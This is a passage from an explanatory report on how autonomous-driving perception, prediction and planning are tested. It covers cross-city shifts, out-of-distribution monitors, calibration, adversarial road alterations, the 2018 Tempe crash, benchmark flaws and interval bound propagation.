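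### Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore

Many cross-city tests use nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston, where cars drive on the right, and Singapore, where they drive on the left. The standard split mixes the two cities, but Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained an end-to-end planner on one city and measured how far its three-second paths were from the human driver's and how often those paths would have led to a collision.

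| Trained in | Tested in | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.60 m | 0.32% |
| Boston | Singapore | 5.86 m | 6.19% |
| Singapore | Singapore | 0.87 m | 0.58% |
| Singapore | Boston | 1.11 m | 0.62% |

Naeinian and colleagues suggest that switching to the other side of the road explains much of the drop in performance. It can't be the whole explanation, because the planner trained in Singapore also had to switch sides and its performance dropped much less. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

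Other planners perform better after the same move from Boston to Singapore. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for SparseDrive, a planner trained in Boston. Its path error rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts, and its collision rate rose from 0.01 per cent to between 0.10 and 0.51 per cent. *RoCA* (2025) reports an error of only 0.544 metres for SparseDrive on the same transfer. Results for this pair of cities therefore differ about tenfold, depending on the planner and on how each team trained and measured it.

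Perception also gets worse in cities missing from the training data. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested networks in Boston after training them on either Boston and Singapore or Singapore alone. Without Boston in the training data, the detection score fell from 16.5 to 10.2, and a score for labelling the road layout fell from 76.0 to 43.5. Leaving out Boston also removed more than half of the training samples, which could account for some of the loss. However, once the team had added synthetic Boston-style images, cutting the real training data to a fifth lowered the layout score only from 50.8 to 47.9, so the missing city probably mattered more than the smaller amount of data.

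The obvious remedy is to collect local data. *To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner trained at four Japanese sites on three new ones. Its path strayed sideways from the line of the starting lane by an average of 12.4 metres, and fine-tuning on 20 scenes from one of the new sites reduced this to 6.9 metres. The planner did worst at an open park, whereas all the training sites had paired opposing lanes.

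These planning scores need checking against the planned paths. Two other adaptation methods in the same study had small sideways errors partly because their planned paths barely moved the car. Fine-tuning on several cities in another dataset improved the planned paths but made driving in closed-loop simulation worse.

### More pedestrians than in training

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied a change in the mix of traffic. Planners trained on US and Singaporean data were run in simulations of 1,182 real scenes from four German cities and San Francisco, with far more pedestrians and cyclists than the training data. The planners received the positions of objects instead of camera images, so unfamiliar appearance couldn't affect the results. But the road layouts were also new, and the test doesn't separate their effect from that of the traffic mix.

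The scores of planners that imitate human drivers fell by up to 76 per cent. A planner built from hand-written rules made less progress but had the fewest collisions. The scores fell even though the team had loosened several scoring limits. For example, a car could stray 3 metres outside the drivable area before it counted as a violation, up from 0.3 metres.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Carmakers can't record every city or every object that might fall off a lorry. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Uhlemeyer et al., 2022) describes how engineers train networks on a closed set of classes and then deploy them in an open world. A car therefore needs a runtime monitor to check its inputs. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2024) describes out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a check on assumptions that are implicit in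 the training data.

The monitor first computes a score for how unfamiliar the input is. A simple score uses the probabilities $p_k(x)$ that the network gives to its known labels:

$$s(x)=1-\max_k p_k(x).$$

If the network labels a stop sign "stop" with a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03. If it labels a shopping trolley "bicycle" with a probability of 0.40, the score is 0.60. The monitor compares the score with a threshold, which engineers choose using test images of familiar and unfamiliar objects. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags the trolley and accepts the stop sign.

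In the last step, an ADAS can respond by warning the driver, while an ADS has to slow down, keep a greater distance or stop. Lowering the threshold, like making Tesla's camera warnings more sensitive, reduces misses but increases false alarms.

The simple score fails when a network is confidently wrong, and *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) reports that networks tend to be overconfident about objects absent from their training data. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) instead models how common each combination of image features is among the training images, and treats rare combinations as unfamiliar regardless of the label the network predicts.

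### What a small false-alarm rate means

Each threshold gives a detection rate (the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged) and a false-alarm rate (the share of familiar inputs flagged). Plotting one against the other for every threshold produces the ROC curve. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, if there are no ties:

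$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{unfamiliar}})>s(x_{\text{familiar}})\big).$$

Guessing gives an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.5, and perfect separation of familiar from unfamiliar inputs gives 1. FPR95, the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection, describes one point on the curve. The tester sets the threshold to flag 95 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs, then measures the share of familiar inputs it also flags.

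A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary frames, the driver gets 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. At 0.1 per cent, the driver still gets 36 an hour. To average no more than one false alarm in ten hours, the monitor can wrongly flag at most 1 in 360,000 frames. Engineers can require an alarm to persist over several frames, but false alarms probably cluster in neighbouring frames, as missed detections do.

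Most road benchmarks count pixels or lidar points instead of frames, and very few of these pixels or points belong to unfamiliar objects. *ReinSeg* (2026) uses a lidar test set with about 193.9 million points, of which 87,499 belong to unknown objects. A detector with an FPR95 of 1 per cent would correctly flag about 83,000 points and wrongly flag about 1.9 million, or about 23 false alarms for every correct detection.

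AUROC can hide this problem. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) reports that SML, a 2021 method, has an AUROC of 96.9 per cent on one benchmark but an average precision of only 36.6 per cent. Average precision is high only when most of the flagged pixels are unfamiliar, so it is the better measure when unknown objects are rare.

### Sofas, cones and lost cargo

SegmentMeIfYouCan has an anomaly track, where unknown objects can appear anywhere in an image, and an obstacle track for small objects on the road. Scores on both have risen quickly. The table includes PEBAL, a method from 2022, and UNO, from 2024.

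| Method | Anomaly track: average precision | Anomaly track: FPR95 | Obstacle track: average precision | Obstacle track: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 49.1 | 40.8% | 5.0 | 12.7% |
| UNO | 96.3 | 2.0% | 93.2 | 0.2% |
| Mu and colleagues | 96.6 | 2.5% | 90.6 | 0.07% |
| Delić and colleagues | 95.9 | 4.1% | 95.5 | 0.04% |

The best obstacle result, 0.04 per cent, still amounts to about 840 false pixels in an image of 2,048 by 1,024. If they were all in one place, they would form a patch of 29 by 29 pixels, which a planner could take for an obstacle. The benchmark figure doesn't show whether such patches appear in every frame or only in a few.

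The method PixOOD has the highest average precision, 93.6, in Mu and colleagues' comparison on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a benchmark with many very small obstacles. In tests by Delić and colleagues on validation images from the same benchmark, PixOOD scores only 40.6 without extra processing. The two papers cite different publications of PixOOD, so they may have used different versions, and a buyer should ask which one a supplier is quoting. PixOOD is also weak on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, with an FPR95 of 54 per cent, so a high rank on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a high rank on another.

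A distribution shift can disable the monitor that engineers installed to detect it. Testers can check for this with the newer ISSU benchmark, which has its own training images, by comparing a monitor trained on those images with one trained on another dataset. Delić and colleagues report that UNO had an FPR95 of 3.0 per cent on the benchmark's static road anomalies when trained on ISSU images, but 92.9 per cent when trained on the older Cityscapes images. In the second case, it would have had to flag nearly the whole image to catch 95 per cent of the unknown pixels.

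Benchmarks also define unknown objects differently. *DriveOSS* (2026) counts any object outside its 19 known classes that lies on or right beside the drivable surface, but leaves out benches and bus shelters farther away. Mu and colleagues point out that a traffic cone looks the same at the roadside and in the lane but is dangerous only in the lane. They moved ordinary background objects onto the road in more than 6,000 training images so their network would learn from position as well as texture.

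Speed is another obstacle to using these monitors in cars. The method by Delić and colleagues takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 107 metres in that time.

### Calibrated at home, misleading abroad

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on about 90 per cent of the signs to which it gives 90 per cent confidence. To measure this, testers sort $n$ outputs into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

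$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here acc is a group's accuracy and conf is its average confidence. Suppose a classifier classifies 600 signs with 95 per cent confidence and gets 93 per cent of them right, and classifies another 400 with 70 per cent confidence and gets 60 per cent right. The error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points.

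Régnier and colleagues include temperature scaling among the ways to correct such errors. Just before its final step, a classifier has a raw score $z_k$ for each label. Temperature scaling divides all of these by the same number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top label gets a confidence of 94 per cent at $T=1$ and 74 per cent at $T=2$. Changing $T$ doesn't alter the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose the $T$ that makes confidence match accuracy on labelled images kept out of training.

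Those images usually come from the same places as the training data, and the correction is reliable only for similar images. Suppose the classifier is right on 90 per cent of the German signs to which it gives 90 per cent confidence. Abroad, it gives the same confidence to 1,000 signs, but 300 are of types missing from its list, so it gets those 300 wrong. Even if it still classifies 90 per cent of the other 700 correctly, it is right on only 630 of the 1,000. A higher $T$ would lower its confidence in the familiar signs too, and for the unfamiliar ones the probabilities would still add up to 1 over labels that don't include the right answer.

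Li and colleagues found a related failure in their Japanese tests. They had used scenes from the training sites to set limits on the planner's likely error. A statistical test showed that errors at the new sites followed a different pattern ($p=0.0035$), so the guarantee behind those limits no longer applied.

### Which pedestrians does the detector miss?

A training set can also contain too few people from some groups. Fernández Llorca et al. cite preliminary studies that found significant differences in pedestrian detection between adults and children, between men and women, and between people with lighter and darker skin. They regard training data as the main source of such bias.

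A detector's average detection rate depends on the mix of pedestrians, which varies by neighbourhood. If a detector finds 96 per cent of adults and 86 per cent of children, it finds 95.5 per cent of all pedestrians in an area where one in twenty is a child, and 92 per cent near a school where two in five are children.

The size and cause of the gaps are harder to establish. Large datasets usually lack labels for age, sex or skin tone, and annotators who add them from photographs may guess or fall back on stereotypes. Small groups also provide weak evidence. If a detector finds 92 per cent of 200 children and 95 per cent of 5,000 adults, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 4 percentage points, so the 3-point gap could be due to chance. Fernández Llorca et al. cite a newer study with more than 140,000 annotated attributes, enough to allow firmer comparisons.

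The cause of these gaps is also open to dispute. Children are shorter and so take up fewer pixels, and a gap between skin tones might depend on how many of the photographs were taken at night. Testers can measure how much of a gap remains between people of the same height in the image and in the same light. That comparison helps engineers choose a remedy, but the car still has to detect children at their actual height. Fernández Llorca et al. cite a report for the European Commission, according to which deploying automated vehicles would be unethical if any group's risk rose, even if the overall risk fell.

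### Have large pretrained models closed the gaps?

Many recent systems start from a large vision model that has learned general features from huge image collections, often without labels. This helps a great deal in detecting unknown objects. Delić and colleagues compared the same network pretrained with labels on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, and with DINOv3, a newer label-free method. With DINOv3, average precision rose from 51.9 to 68.7 and FPR95 fell from 17.7 to 7.8 per cent. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) raised average precision on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from 46.0 to 69.5 by adding features from a model that links images with text.

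The advantage is less clear across benchmarks. UNO, which doesn't build on such a model, has almost the best scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track. On ISSU's static road anomalies, after training on Cityscapes, the DINOv3-based method did much better than UNO on FPR95 (16.9 against 92.9 per cent, where lower is better) but worse on average precision (32.1 against 55.5). PixOOD, which uses an earlier model from the DINO family, did badly on both measures.

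Objects that count as unknown in these tests may also be familiar to the model, because testers can leave sofas out of the driving data but rarely control what was in the pretraining images. The same doubt applies to the best cross-city result from Naeinian and colleagues. A planner pretrained without labels on nuScenes had a path error of 0.79 metres in Boston and 0.95 in Singapore, a far smaller rise than the original planner's. But nuScenes covers both cities, and the paper doesn't describe removing Singapore from the pretraining images.

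General pretraining did less for that planner. With a very large model pretrained on ImageNet, its error rose from 0.59 metres in its home city, Boston, to 3.61 in Singapore. With a smaller one, the error rose less, from 2.38 to 3.50, but only because it was already high in Boston. *The Constant Eye* (2026) reports better results when only appearance changes. In its examples, a planner with a DINO model stayed in its lane under visual changes that led the original planner onto hazardous paths. Pretrained models seem to help most when familiar things look different. The evidence that they help with the unfamiliar layouts and traffic of a new city is much weaker.

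## How are prediction, planning and the whole driving system tested?

A motion predictor uses a map and the recent positions of road users to forecast where each will be over the next few seconds. A planner uses these forecasts to choose the car's path. Both tasks can have several acceptable answers, unlike labelling a stop sign. A cyclist at a junction may turn or go straight on, and a car can pass a parked van safely at several distances. Testers therefore have to decide what makes a forecast or path wrong before they can count errors.

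### Scoring a forecast

Most tests compare the forecast with the path the road user actually took. If $\hat y_t$ is the forecast position at step $t$, $y_t$ the real one and $T$ the number of steps, the average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat y_T-y_T\rVert.$$

A forecast that is off by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres after one, two and three seconds has an ADE of 1.0 metre and an FDE of 1.5 metres.

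Many predictors output several possible paths, and testers often use a best-of-K score, which counts only the path closest to the real one. Suppose a predictor gives six paths for a car approaching a bend. One exactly matches the path the car then takes around the bend, and the other five run straight on into a field. The best-of-six error is zero, just as it would be if the other five paths stayed on the road. The correct path isn't known when the planner makes its decision, so the five bad ones may affect it. Fernández Llorca et al. call this score potentially misleading and say that an ideal metric would also show that a model generates no bad paths. Counting the paths that leave the road, five out of six here, detects some of the bad paths.

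Averages over a whole dataset hide failures too, because most recorded driving is repetitive and nearly straight. If 95 per cent of the cases are straight driving with an error of 0.5 metres and 5 per cent are turns with an error of 4 metres, the average error is only 0.68 metres. Fernández Llorca et al. suggest sorting the cases by type of interaction, such as following a leader or avoiding a collision, and scoring each type separately.

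### Bending the road

Predicted vehicle paths almost never leave the road on standard test data. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021) tests whether this holds on roads of other shapes. It uses three predictors trained on Argoverse, a dataset from parts of Pittsburgh and Miami. Each predictor takes two seconds of a vehicle's motion as input and forecasts the next three.

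The team altered the map ahead of the vehicle by moving each point sideways:

$$(s_x,\;s_y)\;\rightarrow\;(s_x,\;s_y+f(s_x-b)).$$

Here $s_x$ is the distance along the road, $s_y$ is the sideways position, and $b$ marks where the alteration starts. The function $f$ produces a single turn, two opposite turns or a series of ripples. A car can't take every bend at every speed, so the tests also limited the vehicle's approach speed to $\sqrt{\mu g R}$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient (0.7), $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $R$ is the radius of the tightest bend. For a radius of 50 metres, this is about 67 km/h.

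| Predictor | Forecast leaves the road, original scenes | Forecast leaves the road, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% |

The rule-based program stayed on the road, so a car could drive the altered scenes. The percentages are worst-case rates, because the search tried many alterations of each scene and kept the most damaging one. LaneGCN's 66 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it fails on two out of three real bends. With the gentlest alterations, its rate was 8 per cent. The team also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for roads resembling the altered ones and found real places where the model failed. The paper gives these only as examples, without a failure rate.

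Bahari and colleagues suspect that the predictors rely too little on the map. In most training samples, a vehicle's past motion shows where it is going, but the altered scenes put a bend after a straight approach. Retraining LaneGCN with altered scenes cut its failure rate from 66 to 46 per cent. Its ADE and FDE on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 and 2.98 metres, so a test that used only those two metrics would have missed both the fault and the improvement.

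Newer predictors still have this weakness to varying degrees. In *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024), altered roads raised the off-road score of the predictor Autobots about fourfold on Argoverse 2, and that of Wayformer about sixfold. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that 66 per cent of the paths from another model, HPTR, left the road, compared with 1.0 per cent for a predictor guided by the road's boundaries. Building the road into the predictor's design seems to work much better than adding bends to its training data. A forecast that stays on the road can still be wrong, for example by putting a car in the wrong lane.

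### A shift of under five centimetres

In an earlier paper, *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, the same research group (Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues, 2021) tested six pedestrian predictors with a version of the PGD attack. The attack shifts one person's observed positions until the model forecasts that this person will collide with someone else. In the paper's main example, the model forecast from the unaltered positions that two people would pass each other safely, but a shift of less than 5 cm made it forecast a collision.

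The team allowed shifts of up to 20 cm because methods for locating people are off by more than that on average. Ordinary measurement errors are therefore larger than the shift in the example, but they rarely form the most harmful pattern. To find out how often such errors cause false collisions, testers need to add realistic errors at random and count the false collisions that result.

Larger shifts also make it harder to say what counts as a failure. *Stay on Track* (2023) gives the example of a vehicle that swerves within its lane, where a forecast that it will enter the opposite lane could well be reasonable. A wrong forecast can't be justified this way when a pedestrian has moved by less than the width of a hand.

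### Errors that fade and errors that grow

A planner recalculates its path many times on a journey, so one bad forecast may do no harm. Suppose that each second the software adds a sideways error $e$ and carries over a share $k$ of the car's existing offset $d$ from its proper line:

$$d_{t+1}=k\,d_t+e.$$

If new errors add 10 cm to the car's offset each second ($e$) and the software corrects half of the existing offset in that time ($k=0.5$), the offset settles at $e/(1-k)$, or 20 cm. If the software corrects nothing ($k=1$), the car is 1 metre off after ten seconds. If the unfamiliar position makes the software perform worse, so that the existing offset grows by 20% each second ($k=1.2$), the car is 2.6 metres off after the same time. A test on recorded data measures $e$, but measuring $k$ requires a test in which the car's position depends on its earlier errors.

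In the stop-sign simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues, the errors diminished because the tracker kept the sign in memory. But small perception errors can also combine with design decisions elsewhere in the software and lead to a death.

### Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental ADS killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct how the software had classified her and what path it had predicted for her.

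| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
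| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways. When the label stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only after it had continuously labelled the person as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

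By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than the software allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. The human operator was meant to step in but had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The car was travelling at about 39 mph just before it hit her.

The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph can stop in about 41 metres. The car was roughly 50 metres away when the software first labelled her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, so a correct forecast at that moment would have left enough room to stop.

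The sensors reported no fault, and radar had detected the woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected an object. A test of labels on single frames might have counted "bicycle" as a small error. A prediction test with clean, consistently labelled tracks would have missed the problem, because it arose from how the software handled changes of label. To find such faults, testers can feed the predictor the unstable labels that the real detector produces, and measure how often a label changes while the object stays the same.

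Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made this assessment itself, and it covered only the situation its engineers had most reason to fix.

### From a crash to a set of tests

To find out whether such a fix works more widely, testers create many variations of the original event. Régnier and colleagues adopt three levels of scenario detail from UN guidelines. A functional scenario describes the situation in plain words, such as "a person pushes a bicycle across a main road at night". A logical scenario gives each element a range, such as a walking speed of 0.5 to 2 metres per second and a car speed of 30 to 70 km/h. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, so that another tester can repeat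 it exactly.

The number of concrete scenarios quickly becomes too large to test. Eight elements with ten values each give 100 million combinations, and a coarser grid may miss the dangerous ones. Testers can instead have a program search for failures. Régnier and colleagues describe a method that first defines a failure, such as following another car with too short a time gap. The program finds one failing scenario, then looks for others far from those it has already found, to map where the system fails. The border of a failing region consists of scenarios with both passing and failing neighbours. In one example, nearly a third of all scenarios lay on a border. The share of failures found this way does not indicate how often they would occur in traffic.

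The first scenarios can come from crash records, risk analyses or recorded driving. Crash records mostly describe the failures of human drivers, and Kriston and colleagues reported that automated vehicles can fail differently. Searches are therefore most valuable for finding kinds of failure that have not yet appeared in a crash.

### Checking one output against another

Testers cannot write down the correct steering angle for each of a million generated scenarios. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking that related inputs give consistently related outputs. For example, a program that calculates absolute values must give the same result for 2 and −2, and a tester can check this without knowing the result. Similarly, a driving model should steer through a bend at nearly the same angle after an image generator changes the weather from sunshine to rain.

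People have to choose the relations, and a poor choice can penalise good driving. If the relation requires the same speed in clear air and thick fog, a planner that sensibly slows down will fail. A better relation would require only that the speed in fog be no higher than in clear air. A pass is also weak evidence, since a model that always steers straight ahead gives consistent outputs. A failure is stronger evidence because, if the relation is sound, at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

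### The dispute over neuron coverage

Programmers measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, because a fault in code that no test has run will stay hidden. The closest equivalent for a neural network is neuron coverage, the share of its $N$ neurons that at least one input $x$ in the test set $X$ activates:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\big|\{\,i:\;n_i(x)>0\text{ for some }x\in X\,\}\big|}{N}.$$

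Here $n_i(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$. The research tools DeepXplore and DeepTest generate new test images designed to raise this figure.

Régnier and colleagues doubt that neuron coverage is worth raising. Ordinary programs often have separate code for handling errors, so coverage shows whether the tests have reached it. A network has no such separate part, and largely the same neurons may be active for a right answer and a wrong one. Tools designed to raise coverage also tend to generate many faulty images, which people then have to sort out. Some researchers use a generative model to keep the images realistic, but right and wrong answers may still activate largely the same neurons. Full coverage can also leave most combinations of neurons untested, since 1,000 neurons can be on or off in $2^{1000}$ combinations and a test set could activate each neuron once while trying very few of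 them.

Coverage of situations is easier to interpret. Régnier and colleagues describe a formal model of one car and two moving obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid, which has 27,168 states and 50,719 transitions. Software can generate tests that cover every transition in such a model, but the tests don't cover situations outside it, such as those with a third obstacle.

### Does a good planned path mean good driving?

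Testers judge end-to-end models by the planned path or the resulting drive. An open-loop test replays a recording and scores the planned path, but the car does not follow it. In a closed-loop test, the car drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions change its later sensor input.

The oldest open-loop score is the distance between the model's path and the human driver's. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) cites two findings about this score from nuScenes. A simple network that received only the car's own motion matched planners that used cameras, and those planners scored only slightly worse when researchers blanked their cameras. A planner whose open-loop score barely changes under fog or noise may therefore be ignoring the images.

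NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, scores the consequences of a four-second plan instead. Its score, PDMS, is

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12},$$

where NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. Benchmarks report the result as a percentage. A plan that drives off the road scores zero, however comfortable it is. The other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts the first version of NAVSIM as an open-loop test. The second version adds a further stage with synthetic images that depend on the first plan.

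Bench2Drive tests driving systems in a fully closed loop, on 220 routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop test results. Across seven models, path error had no significant rank correlation with the driving score. The paper reports a correlation of −0.36, but the values in its table give about −0.14. NAVSIM's score had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight models. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found a similar contrast with another simulator.

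Eight models is a small sample, and the results for individual components are less reassuring than the result for the total score. NAVSIM's collision component correlated at only 0.45 with the driving score, compared with 0.83 for progress along the route. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight and ranked third on NAVSIM, but came fifth on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. These benchmarks partly reward progress, and a carmaker might reasonably give collisions more weight than they do.

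Better perception may also raise these scores less than expected. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) gave planners the true state of the scene instead of camera images. The best planner scored 87.9 on NAVSIM, while the strongest camera-based model in that comparison scored 84.0. Several models in the table by Wang and colleagues score above 90 with ordinary sensors.

### How much of the driving did the model do?

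Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's default controller can replace the model's steering angle with one that points towards the next target on the route. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. They switched off this override and reran two well-known models on a ten-route subset.

| Driver | Score with default controller | Score with the model's own steering |
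|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| Fixed speed, steering to the target, no sensors | 48.6 | Not applicable |

A program that ignores its sensors therefore came within five points of both models. The test used only ten routes, but a drop from 53 to 20 is unlikely to be due to chance. The benchmark's comfort score had a different flaw. It rates each second separately and always counts a stationary car as comfortable, so a car that drives jerkily for ten seconds and then gets stuck for ninety scores at least 90 per cent. Across eight models, comfort had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary. When the team scored comfort by distance driven, the correlation fell to 0.06.

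The top scores on Bench2Drive are now close to the maximum. *ROSE-Drive* (2026), which adds a layer of runtime software to existing driving models, reaches 97.7. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a slightly lower score, 97.0, for PDM-Lite, an expert program whose driving many models learn from. According to the same paper, each route is only about 150 metres long and contains a single hazard, and the test towns also appear in the training data.

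*Fail2Drive* (2026) was designed to expose failures that familiar test conditions hide. It pairs each route that contains an unfamiliar object, layout or behaviour with a normal route at the same location, so a drop in score can't be due to a harder junction. With the same driving model, ROSE-Drive scores 87.4 on this benchmark, up from 74.8 for the model alone. This is a strong result, but the score is an average across different sets of routes and may hide a lower score on the unfamiliar ones.

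### Damaged inputs while the car is driving

Other variants introduce faults during the drive. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) describes Bench2Drive-Robust, which tests models with failing camera streams, errors in the car's estimate of its own state, and delayed controls. A control delay of 0.2 seconds wouldn't affect an open-loop score, but at 50 km/h the car travels 2.8 metres before it responds.

Hidden Hazards also criticises the usual practice of damaging the whole image or a whole camera. Its own test controls where the damage falls relative to the hazard. Dirt over the sky may have no effect, while the same amount of dirt over a child hides the hazard, and an average over random positions would combine these cases.

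Small closed-loop tests leave room to report only the most favorable results. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* lets models adjust themselves while driving through severe noise, and the driving score rose for all five models it tested. However, it used only ten routes, and where it tried several settings, it reported the one with the highest score after adaptation. The best-of-K problem also appears in end-to-end testing. According to GWMDriveVLA, some recent driving models are scored on the best of several sampled paths, chosen with knowledge of the right answer, which a car on the road does not have.

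### Simulator, test track and public road

Closed-loop results are only as reliable as the simulator. To check the simulator, testers run the same concrete scenario in simulation and on a track and compare the car's behaviour. Suppose the simulated car stops 2.0 metres from a dummy pedestrian, while the real car stops between 0.6 and 1.0 metres away in five runs. Both pass, but the simulator overstates the gap by at least a metre, so in a slightly harder scenario the car could pass in simulation and hit the dummy on the track. Comparing distances, speeds and the moment of first detection reveals much more than comparing pass/fail verdicts. The scoring software also needs checking, as the comfort score shows.

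| Method | What it contributes | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Many scenarios, exact repeats and dangerous situations without danger | Imperfect copies of sensors, weather and people |
| Test track | A real car under controlled conditions, and a check on the simulator | Slow and costly, with few layouts, little choice of weather and dummies for people |
| Public road | Real traffic, weather and infrastructure, and a check on both other methods | Little control, poor repeatability and risk to the public |

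Régnier and colleagues, who draw these comparisons largely from UN work, warn that no check can prove a simulator valid for every scenario. If a simulator matches track results for braking on a dry road, that is little evidence that it will be accurate for a wet bend, so testers should compare simulation and track results near the conditions where the system starts to fail. They can also combine the two methods by driving a real car on an empty track while a computer adds virtual traffic to what the car senses. This lets them test high-speed collision scenarios that would be too dangerous with other real vehicles.

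Testing on public roads exposes vehicles to situations nobody thought to simulate, but it is slow and puts other people at risk. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the crash.

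## Can robustness be proved or statistically guaranteed?

A test without failures shows only that the component works on the tested inputs. Engineers can support claims about untested inputs in two ways. They can prove that a component gives an acceptable output for every input in a defined set, such as all versions of one stop-sign photograph in which no brightness value changes by more than 2 steps. Or they can test a random sample and calculate an upper limit on how often the component fails in a defined population, such as all the stop signs that German cars pass in a year.

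In symbols, a proof for a classifier $f$ establishes that $f(x')=y$ for every $x'$ in a set $S$. A statistical guarantee establishes, with a stated confidence such as 95 per cent, that

$$P_{x\sim D}\big(f(x)\text{ is wrong}\big)\le p,$$

where $D$ is the population and $p$ the limit. Neither claim can replace the other. The proof has no exceptions within $S$, so it holds even against an attacker who picks the worst input, but it doesn't cover an input just outside $S$. The statistical limit covers the whole population, rain included, but it allows some failures, and an attacker can look for them.

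### Interval bounds on a tiny network

Suppose a network has two inputs and two neurons, and a positive score means "stop":

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1+0.5),\quad \text{score}=h_1+h_2-0.3.$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.2$, the score is 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.2. The tester wants to prove that the score stays positive when each input moves by up to 0.1.

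Interval bound propagation replaces each number with its lowest and highest possible values and carries these through the network.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| $h_1$ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
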